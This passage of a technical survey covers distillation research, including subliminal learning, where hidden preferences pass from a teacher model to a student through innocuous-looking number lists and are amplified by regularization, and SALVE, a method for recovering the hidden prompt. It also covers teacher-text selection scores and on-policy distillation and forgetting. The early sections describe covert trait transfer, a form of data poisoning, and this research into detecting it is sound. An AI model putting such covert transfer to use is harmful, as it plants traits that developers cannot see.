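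This suggests that the student stores the trait partly in how it processes the fixed tokens before each question. Hu and colleagues strengthened the effect by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. Training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent the model's input tokens, also strengthened it. With either change, Llama models acquired preferences that ordinary training had barely given them. Developers also use the wording of training prompts to suppress unwanted traits.

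### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. Most other pairings of different models also failed, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because they came from the same saved checkpoint. They concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for a preference to pass between them. But their theorem proves only that a shared starting point is sufficient for some movement towards the teacher, not that it is necessary.

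Tang and colleagues tested the requirement with families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their initial weights or the order of their pre-training data. For each kind of teacher-student pairing, they trained many students and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student trained on unbiased numbers did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
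|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every kind of pairing produced more students that beat the controls than chance would, so transfer doesn't require shared initial weights, shared data or a shared architecture. Transfer was still far stronger within one model. The medians leave out the students that failed to beat the controls, so typical transfer between different models is weaker than the medians in the table. In Pythia, the strongest results between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general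 language ability. Cloud and colleagues had as few as five runs per pairing, so they could easily have missed effects of this size.

A failure to transfer between one teacher and student is also weak evidence about other pairs. Tang and colleagues used checkpoints from different stages of pre-training as teachers and students, and found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. Swapping the teacher and the student could greatly change the amount of transfer.

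Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving out animal names sharply reduced the transfer.

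Ordinary text also passes traits between models more easily than numbers do, possibly because it keeps traces of meaning. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that training on normal-looking answers gave Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models the same preference for a person, place or religion. The post describes this as not strictly subliminal, since the text still has associations with the target. Training on pro-Stalin data sometimes made a model favour Lenin instead, as you would expect if it had learned from such associations. These associations may also help logit-linear selection work across model families, because removing every pair that mentions an animal doesn't remove related ideas.

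### Constraining the student strengthens the effect

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that regularization strengthened the hidden traits a student model picked up from its teacher, even though it usually keeps the student closer to its base model. Regularization is any constraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too freely. One of the constraints they used was the low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to each weight matrix, whose rank is the number of directions in which it can change the matrix. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, Qwen2.5-7B named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when fully fine-tuned and 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter.

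Penalties also increased transfer. A rank-256 adapter trained on 10,000 lists barely acquired the preference, but with a penalty on its weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 adapter did, if not more. In logit-linear selection, a stronger DPO penalty for departing from the starting model had the same effect. Kaplan and colleagues protected old facts by penalizing changes in the model's predictions, so a method that reduces forgetting could increase the transfer of unwanted preferences.

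More data also helped, but only if it was new. With 500,000 different lists, even full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly. When Feng and colleagues repeated 10,000 lists 40 times, high-rank adapters transferred less of the preference than they had with 25,800 lists seen twice. This matches the sum of vectors in the log-linear account, where only new examples cancel the random parts. Feng and colleagues suggest that regularization and varied data both favour simple solutions, and that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model. If so, complex traits may need a higher rank.

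These results resolve two earlier disagreements. Subliminal learning was strongest at the lowest adapter ranks once Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout and found the effect at medium ranks but not at very low ones or under full fine-tuning, so they concluded that low-rank adapters cause it. Transfer also occurs under plain gradient descent, given enough different examples, although Blank and colleagues had concluded that it needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference in each case, so their percentages show how large the effect can get rather than its typical size.

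### Recovering the hidden prompt

The contrast requires a known system prompt, so Hu and colleagues search for the prompt. The system prompt that produced the data gives it the lowest expected surprisal, because the entropy part of expected surprisal is the same for every prompt and the KL divergence part reaches its minimum of zero for the true prompt.

Trying every prompt is impossible, so their method, SALVE, approximates the search in three steps:

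1. Put 128 trainable vectors in place of the system prompt, and adjust them by gradient descent to make the data as probable as possible while the model itself stays fixed.
2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the vectors into words.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence, sampling 16 continuations of each of four drafts and keeping the four versions that give the lowest surprisal on 256 training examples.

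For number lists from Qwen2.5-7B, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The data's average surprisal was 0.437 nats under these prompts, compared with 0.410 under the true prompt. Seven standard prompt-optimization methods never produced a prompt that named the animal, and the methods that lowered surprisal most produced gibberish.

SALVE also recovered the trait from number lists that had barely changed the Llama students, so a dataset can contain a signal that a particular student fails to learn. When Hu and colleagues diluted the biased lists with neutral ones, the animal began to appear in the recovered prompts at about the same dilution at which the students' preferences began to change. The method was much less reliable for steered teachers. On preference pairs from logit-linear selection, at least one of three attempts usually described the hidden trait, while random pairs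 almost always gave generic prompts. A single attempt could still miss the trait. For example, one prompt recovered from the flattery data with Qwen2.5-7B was only an instruction to use a friendly, playful tone and plenty of punctuation.

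## Choosing a teacher's text for a particular student

Developers usually distil a model to pass on a skill, such as solving mathematics problems. More capable teachers often produce weaker students than less capable ones do. Yang and colleagues trained five students on eleven reasoning models' solutions to the same 5,000 problems, using one teacher's solutions at a time. For three of the teachers, the table gives average accuracy (in percent) on four sets of competition problems.

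| Teacher | Teacher itself | Qwen-3-14B | Qwen-3-4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-3B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 26.4 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 47.9 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 61.9 | 51.8 | 33.3 | 28.2 |

Qwen-3-4B-Thinking is the smallest and least accurate of these teachers, but all five students did best with its solutions. Across the eleven teachers, a teacher's accuracy had an average rank correlation of only 0.23 with its students' accuracy, and its size had almost none. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the teachers in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

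Mistakes in the teachers' solutions don't explain this. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teachers using only questions that all nine had answered correctly, and the more accurate teachers still did not consistently produce more accurate students. The pattern also appears outside mathematics. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) studied models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the weakest teacher at solving the tasks, but training on its successful attempts produced the best students at both student sizes tested.

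### Keeping the response the student finds most likely

One possible explanation is that a strong teacher's text lies too far from anything the student would write. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, propose a method based on this idea, called GRAPE:

1. Collect several responses to each prompt, from existing datasets or from different models.
2. Compute the probability that the student gives each response before training, and keep the most likely one.
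3. Fine-tune the student on the chosen responses in the usual way.

Later comparisons average over the tokens, which amounts to choosing the response with the lowest average surprisal. GRAPE keeps every prompt and only chooses among responses, whereas perplexity filtering can discard whole examples.

Zhang and colleagues first tested GRAPE on about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts, using responses from several models with wrong answers removed. It beat training only on responses from the strongest teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, by 2.7 to 13.8 percentage points across four students. It also beat training on three times as many randomly chosen responses, by 3.6 to 17.3 points. The largest gains were for Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 56.7% with GRAPE, 42.9% with the strongest teacher and 39.4% with the larger dataset. Over 90% of the gap between GRAPE and the larger dataset came from mathematics.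 On one benchmark, where the model had to answer by writing a program, accuracy was 66.3% with GRAPE and 22.8% with the larger dataset. Trouble with the answer format may explain part of that difference.

In a second experiment, they chose from existing responses to 350,400 prompts, drawn from the public training data of the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 models. GRAPE beat training on 4.5 times as much data by 2.7 to 6.1 points. It beat a random choice from the same responses by less, roughly 2.5 to 4 points, but this comparison is fairer because the prompts and the amount of data were the same. Choosing by likelihood also helped when all the responses came from one teacher. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from Qwen2.5-72B and trained Mistral-7B on the most likely ones. Mistral-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, was 33.1%, compared with 24.3% when it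 was trained on an existing dataset from the same teacher.

However, when they trained models on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, accuracy was lower than with the original data (29.4% against 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B). They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the solutions.

### When familiar text teaches too little

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that text can be too familiar to the student. Qwen-2.5-7B learned less from the least surprising solutions, written by Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super, than from the slightly more surprising ones written by Qwen-3-8B. It learned even less from the most surprising solutions, written by GPT-OSS-20B. Text that the student already predicts well leaves small residuals, so the student learns little from it.

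Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MI-Distillation*, found a similar pattern with teachers that differed less. They made blends by averaging the parameters of two models from the same family in varying proportions. One, QwQ-32B, reasons at length, and the other, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, gives short solutions. Students with 3 billion parameters usually learned most from a blend. On one set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27.0% after training on QwQ-32B's solutions, 35.0% after training on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's and 39.2% after training on the best blend's. However, the tests apparently cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, which would penalize students that had learned to reason at length.

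### Improbable tokens that rank highly

Yang and colleagues argue that good training text should depart from what the student usually writes but still follow patterns that it knows. To measure this, they combine surprisal with rank, a token's position when the student's possible next tokens are sorted by probability:

$$r_t = 1 + \#\{v : p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\}$$

The most likely token has rank 1. Their score for a response, the rank-surprisal ratio, is

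$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(r_t, 100)}{\sum_t s_t}$$

where $s_t$ is surprisal, and lower is better. A response scores well if its tokens are improbable but the student prefers few alternatives to them. The cap of 100 stops a few very foreign tokens from dominating the sum. Yang and colleagues divide one sum by the other because averaging the ratios of individual tokens is unstable. A token with a probability of 0.99 has rank 1 and a surprisal of 0.01, so its own ratio is about 100. Dividing the sums weights each token's ratio by its surprisal, so such tokens count for little.

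A token can be improbable and still rank highly if the student has more than one habit. Yang and colleagues simulated a student that has a 50-token vocabulary and follows a dominant habit 80% of the time and a minor habit 20% of the time. Each habit assigns about 70% probability to its most likely token and 14% to its second most likely. If these tokens differ between the two habits, the dominant habit's top two tokens have overall probabilities of 0.56 and 0.11. The minor habit's top token has an overall probability of 0.14, so it ranks second even though it is only a quarter as likely as the first.

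They then drew text from each habit, from the mixture and from an unrelated distribution. The last column divides average rank by average surprisal.

| Source of the text | Average surprisal (nats) | Average rank | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant habit | 1.38 | 2.49 | 1.80 |
| Both habits, mixed | 1.67 | 2.93 | 1.75 |
| Minor habit | 2.73 | 4.31 | 1.58 |
| Unrelated distribution | 4.73 | 11.57 | 2.45 |

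Text from the minor habit has the lowest ratio, although its surprisal is about twice that of text from the dominant habit. The simulation explains what kind of text the ratio selects, but it involves no training, so it can't show that a student learns best from such text.

Evidence for that has to come from real students. These are the figures for Qwen-2.5-7B with seven of the eleven teachers:

| Teacher | Average surprisal (nats) | Average capped rank | Ratio | Student's accuracy |
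|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 1.71 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 1.84 | 3.09 | 48.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.65 | 1.87 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.82 | 2.28 | 2.78 | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 2.48 | 3.00 | 47.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.13 | 3.92 | 3.47 | 35.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 5.19 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

Surprisal cannot separate QwQ-32B from DeepSeek-R1, but the ratio can, because QwQ-32B's tokens rank higher. The ratio fails for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which scores better than GPT-OSS-20B but produced a much worse student.

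### How well the ratio works

Across the eleven teachers, the ratio's rank correlation with student accuracy averaged 0.86 and was between 0.82 and 0.92 for each student. The average was 0.59 for rank alone and 0.49 for surprisal alone.

Yang and colleagues also used the ratio to choose training data from 33 solutions to each problem, three from each teacher. Averaged over the five students, accuracy was 44.0% with a random choice, 45.1% with the lowest surprisal, 48.5% with the solution a language model judged best, and 51.3% with the lowest ratio. For four of the students, choosing by the ratio also gave higher accuracy than using the best single teacher. The ratio could also be used to identify good teachers from only 200 solutions each. In a test with six teachers, the two ranked highest by the ratio for each student gave an average accuracy of 48.3%, compared with 48.7% for the two that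 were actually best.

But much of the benefit came from one teacher. QwQ-32B wrote between 45% and 77% of the chosen solutions, depending on the student, and training on its solutions alone gives an average of 50.1%. When Yang and colleagues left out QwQ-32B and three other teachers, the ratio's lead over random choice roughly halved for Qwen-3-14B and shrank by more for Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 50.0%, less than the 52.0% it had reached when trained only on solutions from Qwen-3-8B, which was still in the pool.

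The ratio also depends less on the particular student than its definition suggests. Computing it with Qwen-3-14B for every student lowered the average correlation only from 0.86 to 0.79. A score based on length and the frequency of words such as "check" and "perhaps", which uses no student model, reached 0.65. Apparently some teachers' solutions are better for most students. The teachers differ in length, style and model family, any of which could account for part of the correlation. With only eleven teachers, the result is also sensitive to details such as the cap on ranks. Lowering it from 100 to 50 reduced the correlation to 0.70.

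Selection matters less when a developer can train on everything. Training on one solution per problem from every teacher, 55,000 examples in total, gave an average accuracy of 52.5%, slightly above the 51.3% from 5,000 selected examples. The two strongest students did better with the selected data, but LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 41.5% with the full set and 28.5% with the selection.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns mathematics. Students trained on selected solutions also did better on difficult science questions (40.4%, against 35.3% with random selection), but the study trained students only on mathematics. The correctness of the solutions mattered surprisingly little. When Yang and colleagues discarded wrong solutions before applying the ratio, average accuracy fell slightly, to 50.7%. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026), however, scores the quality of the reasoning separately, on the grounds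 that flawed reasoning harms any student.

### Rival scores and conflicting results

Later in 2026, other researchers compared the ratio with their own scores and found it much less effective than earlier results had suggested. *LARK* uses the same 33 solutions per problem. It estimates how quickly the student's loss on a solution would fall during training from the squared residuals and surprisal of the solution's tokens. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 58.0% when trained on solutions chosen by LARK, 50.9% with the rank-surprisal ratio, 48.4% with random choice and 46.4% with GRAPE. For a student with 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio did no better than random choice.

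LARK tends to select solutions that are more surprising to the student than the average candidate. The student gave the tokens in LARK's selections an average probability of 0.28, compared with 0.45 across all candidates. The remaining probability was concentrated on a few wrong tokens, so the student's predictions were often confident but wrong.

The ranking of teachers also changed. In the LARK experiments, GPT-OSS and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were among the best teachers for Qwen-2.5-7B, and Magistral-Small and Nemotron-Super were among the worst. Yang and colleagues had found the reverse with the same student and pool of solutions. The LARK students trained for half as many passes at half the learning rate, and a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged over four attempts. The LARK comparison of teachers also used only one of the four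 sets of problems. A teacher's text may therefore suit a student under one training schedule and test but not another.

SCAS, the method of Hu and colleagues, instead favours text that is easy for the student. Its score combines average surprisal with the similarity of the tokens' internal representations. For each question, it samples from the lowest-scoring group of correct answers, and it recomputes the scores after each round of training because the student has changed. Across six tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.3% with SCAS, but no more than 46.9% with the rank-surprisal ratio and 31.5% with perplexity. On grade-school mathematics, the student scored 89.4% with SCAS and 20.6% with perplexity. A difference in familiarity alone seems unlikely to cause such a low score, so some of the baselines may have failed for other reasons. The students had also already been instruction-tuned, unlike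 those of Yang and colleagues.

Lan and colleagues also look for text that is surprising but learnable, with a different definition of learnable. If $U_t$ is the total probability of all the tokens that the student ranks above the one in the text, their score is

$$\frac{\sum_t s_t (1 - U_t)^4}{\sum_t s_t}$$

and higher is better. Choosing from the same correct solutions, this score led to an average accuracy of 47.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for perplexity and 44.0% for random choice. Almost two thirds of its lead over perplexity came from a single benchmark, and they did not test it against the rank-surprisal ratio.

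The two scores differ most on confident conflicts, where the training text contradicts a near-certain prediction. Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 0.98, but the text contains the runner-up, which has a probability of 0.02. The runner-up has rank 2 and a surprisal of 3.91, so its rank-surprisal ratio is 0.51, which is excellent. But $U_t$ is 0.98, so Lan and colleagues' score reduces the token's weight almost to zero. Even the minor habit's most likely token in the simulation would lose 96% of its weight. Researchers disagree on which surprising tokens a student can learn from, so the case for moderate surprise remains unsettled.

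All these methods can only choose from existing text. If none of it suits the student, a developer can rewrite it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) does this with a teacher's corrections of mistakes made by student models that operate websites. It measures how much the average surprisal of a correction exceeds that of the student's own text in the same situation. The most surprising tokens in the teacher's original corrections were mostly in the explanations, where the teacher's style is mixed with its reasoning. Rewriting the corrections in the student's style before training kept them close to what the student would have written.

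## Training on text the student writes itself

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher only scores it, so the developer doesn't have to look for teacher text that suits the student. The training text therefore stays close to the student's prior. Several researchers have reported that training on self-written text also protects a model's other abilities, but controlled experiments in 2026 suggested that the learning rate matters more than who writes the text.

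### How on-policy distillation works

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. It generates no text, so this takes only one forward pass.
3. A KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are at each position.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student writes the next response.

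Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, write the loss in a form that also covers ordinary distillation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the student, $q$ is the teacher, $D$ is the divergence and $\rho$ is the model that generates the text. Distillation is on-policy if $\rho$ is the student and off-policy if $\rho$ is the teacher. The student's samples only determine the contexts in which training compares the two models, and the teacher's probabilities are the targets. If the samples were also the targets, they would have no effect on average.

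On-policy distillation takes more compute than off-policy distillation because the student has to keep generating new text throughout training. With off-policy distillation, a developer can collect the teacher's text once and reuse it.

### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, puts the teacher's distribution $q$ first, and reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$, puts the student's distribution $p$ first. Both are zero when the models agree, but they penalize different errors. Suppose a teacher gives each of two good answers a probability of 0.495 and a bad answer 0.01. One student gives all three answers equal probability, while another strongly prefers the first.

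| Student's probabilities | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the first student, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. Reverse KL is lower for the second, which is nearly always right but almost always gives the same good answer. Researchers therefore call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking".

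The two also push differently on the student's logits. For each token $v$, the pushes are

$$\text{forward: } q_v - p_v \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_v\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) - \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\Big]$$

The forward push is the residual from ordinary training, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single observed token. For the second student, it is (−0.485, +0.485, 0), while the reverse push is (−0.052, +0.045, +0.006). Reverse KL multiplies each token's push by the student's probability for that token, so it does little to teach an answer that is improbable under the student, however often the teacher gives it. It can also produce very large pushes if the student assigns high probability to a token that has almost none under the teacher.

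Supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, with the training data acting as the teacher. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as minimizing reverse KL from an ideal, reward-maximizing model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning might cause less forgetting. In a simulation, a model had one probability peak for old knowledge and another for a new task. Learning the new task with forward KL took probability away from the old peak, while reverse KL moved the new peak into place and left the old one largely intact.

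The direction of the KL divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. A developer who has the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary can use either direction with text from either model.

### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation usually needs a teacher that is better than the student. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its context, which the frozen copy used by Kaplan and colleagues did not have. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the extra information is an expert's demonstration of the task. The student answers without seeing the demonstration and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

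Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, instead use feedback on the student's own attempt, such as an error message from a program. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), scores each possible next token by its log-probability contrast, with the feedback as the added context. Training makes a token more likely if the feedback raises its probability, and less likely if the feedback lowers it. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was that the function should not include $n$. When the model rescored its answer with this feedback, its probabilities fell only at the few tokens where the mistake was.

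Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and grades each one relative to the group's average, so every token in a response gets the same weight. If all the responses fail, they get the same grade and the model learns nothing from them.

On programming problems with detailed feedback, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many generated responses to match GRPO's final accuracy. On science questions and tool use, the only feedback for a failed attempt was a successful attempt at the same question. SDPO still scored higher overall (70.2% against 66.6%), although GRPO did better on biology. To keep training stable, the researchers used a teacher that changed more slowly than the student. However, these results measure how well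 the model learns new tasks, and a method that learns faster may also forget more.

### Distance from the base model predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, varying the settings to find each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and performance on earlier ones. At similar accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept almost all of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while the fine-tuned models lost much more. The reinforcement learning used a reward based only on success or failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

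To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a small image classifier that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to label digits and pictures of clothing, and then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even label was correct for an image of an even digit, so many solutions were equally accurate. Supervised fine-tuning imposed one arbitrary solution, such as labelling every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while reinforcement learning rewarded any correct label.

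The best predictor of forgetting on clothing was the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, measured on the digits with the base model first. This comparison doesn't involve a teacher. A single curve relating KL divergence to forgetting explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both methods, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

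Shenfeld and colleagues then changed the distance directly by calculating which correct labels were closest to the base model's predictions and fine-tuning the classifier on those. The classifier forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning if its targets are close to the base model's predictions.

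Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation is that reinforcement learning reweights what the model already does. Suppose a base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only its correct samples creates a target that gives them 0.75 and 0.25. KL(target ‖ base) is then 0.92 nats, the lowest possible for a target that is always correct. For a teacher that always gives the second answer, it is 2.30 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that an idealized form of reinforcement learning ends at the solution closest to the base model, but neural networks don't generally meet the proof's conditions.

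Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Who writes the text | Uses wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Less |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model in training | No | Less |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Another model | No | More |
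| SimPO | Other models | Yes | More |

Shenfeld and colleagues concluded that the difference came from on-policy data, not negative examples. But the comparison also changed how far the model had to move, because its own correct answers are closer to what it would already produce than GPT-4o's are.

### Fine-tuning on self-written answers

If a close target reduces forgetting, ordinary fine-tuning on low-surprisal text should also cause less forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on Python problems with four versions of the solutions. The last two columns show relative changes in accuracy.

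| Training text | Average perplexity | Python problems | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Reference solutions, rephrased by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Reference solutions with surprising tokens masked | – | +3.2% | −0.2% |

The last version masked every token that the model had given a probability below 0.4, which excluded about 22% of the tokens from the loss. The masking took under five minutes, compared with almost 17 GPU hours to sample and check the model's own solutions.

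But masking helped even when it didn't target surprising tokens. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on other tasks fell by 38.2% without masking, by 8.6% when Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of the tokens, and by 7.9% when they masked the least surprising quarter. Masking the most surprising quarter eliminated the loss, so the other two methods achieved over three quarters of its benefit. Fine-tuning Gemma on the unmasked reference solutions also made it worse at Python, so the baseline may have used poor training settings.

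The size of the parameter change does not explain the results either. Rephrased solutions changed Gemma's parameters about as much as reference solutions did, but accuracy on other tasks fell by only 3.2%. Llama models trained with regularization had parameter changes similar in size to those under masking, but still forgot more than models trained with masking.

Prashant and colleagues found that masking also keeps the model from learning many new facts, so it works best when the model already has most of the skill. Training on self-written answers has a similar limit, because it includes no correct solutions to problems the model never solves.

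Self-written answers may also go out of date as the model changes. *Retaining by Doing* reports that answers sampled only from the initial model were not enough to prevent forgetting, but sampling new answers before each pass through the data reduced it substantially. In the Llama result, by contrast, one set of self-written solutions was enough. As a compromise, *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) proposes using sampling to turn existing off-policy data into text closer to the model's own, then fine-tuning on that text as usual.

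### Changing one factor at a time

Piskorz and colleagues tested whether it matters who writes the training text when everything else stays the same. They distilled 8-billion-parameter teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and arithmetic puzzles. For each task, they separately varied who wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, and repeated every combination three times.

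The learning rate had by far the largest effect on forgetting. Average accuracy on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. On-policy students did not reliably forget less than off-policy students trained with the same learning rate and KL direction. In a finer sweep on the arithmetic puzzles, off-policy students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison.

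On-policy text also did not improve accuracy on the new tasks. The best on-policy setting averaged 72%, and the best off-policy setting 73%. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave between 71% and 73% in every setting, while reverse KL gave between 35% and 72%. Reverse KL did poorly on teacher-written text at the lower learning rate. This fits how reverse KL works, since it hardly raises the probability of tokens that the student rarely produces.

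On-policy text had other advantages. Students trained on it did roughly 10% to 15% better on harder arithmetic puzzles, though this lead did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. On-policy training with reverse KL also kept students from copying a teacher's habit of answering in Spanish.

The main pattern held for Qwen models, without gradient clipping, and with longer mathematical solutions. On the longer solutions, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the best accuracy, but Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and most tasks needed only about 100 tokens per answer. Small errors accumulate less in such short answers, so the experiments may understate the value of on-policy text for long ones.

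### When self-distillation forgets more

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, kept the text on-policy and varied the training objective. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using either SDPO or GRPO. Models trained using SDPO with a frozen teacher learned the first two subjects better, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics against 44.7% with GRPO. By the end of the sequence, their mathematics score had dropped to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and their tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. Models trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

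Part of the problem was an unstable teacher, since a teacher that changes constantly can pick up the student's errors and pass them back to it. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third subject. In a separate test on only mathematics, replacing these continuous updates with equivalent updates every ten steps raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 65.3% to 71.8%.

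Even a stable teacher may give the student a target far from the base model. Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target is at least as far from the base model, in KL divergence, as the closest distribution with the same success rate. The teacher is conditioned on a particular solution or piece of feedback, so it may favour that wording or format even when other answers are equally good, whereas GRPO rewards any correct answer. SDPO changed the model's parameters and responses more than GRPO did. Averaging the parameters of the mathematics-trained model with the original ones raised its score on difficult science questions from 58.7% to 62.3%, close to the original 62.9%, but reduced its mathematics performance somewhat.

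Self-distillation from demonstrations worked better in an earlier test. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* reports that one model learned three skills in turn and kept the earlier ones. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that this method treats the informed teacher as the complete target, which favours learning over retention, so forgetting should depend heavily on how much the extra information changes the teacher's predictions.

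*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, October 2026) is a theory paper about a case where the information changes very little. It models reasoning as a path through a graph, in which most steps are routine and a few are essential. A hint names only the essential steps on a correct path. Self-distillation updates the model only where those steps begin, while supervised fine-tuning updates it at every step of the path. Under their assumptions, Uemura and Suzuki prove that self-distillation preserves the essential steps the model has learned, but fine-tuning can overwrite old paths that conflict with new ones. If a model uses ten old paths equally often and four conflict with the new task, fine-tuning eventually reduces its success on the old task to 60% or less.

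Uemura and Suzuki's result assumes that related tasks never conflict on an essential step, so all conflicts involve routine steps, which self-distillation leaves alone. This makes the guarantee much weaker for real tasks. In their experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation preserved algebra performance while the model learned probability, and fine-tuning did not. But they also limited the shift a hint could cause in the teacher's predictions to 0.1 nats, so the self-distilled model had a closer target as well as fewer updates. SDPO in *Denser ≠ Better* trained on far more tokens, which may explain why it forgot so much more.

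### What the disagreement comes down to

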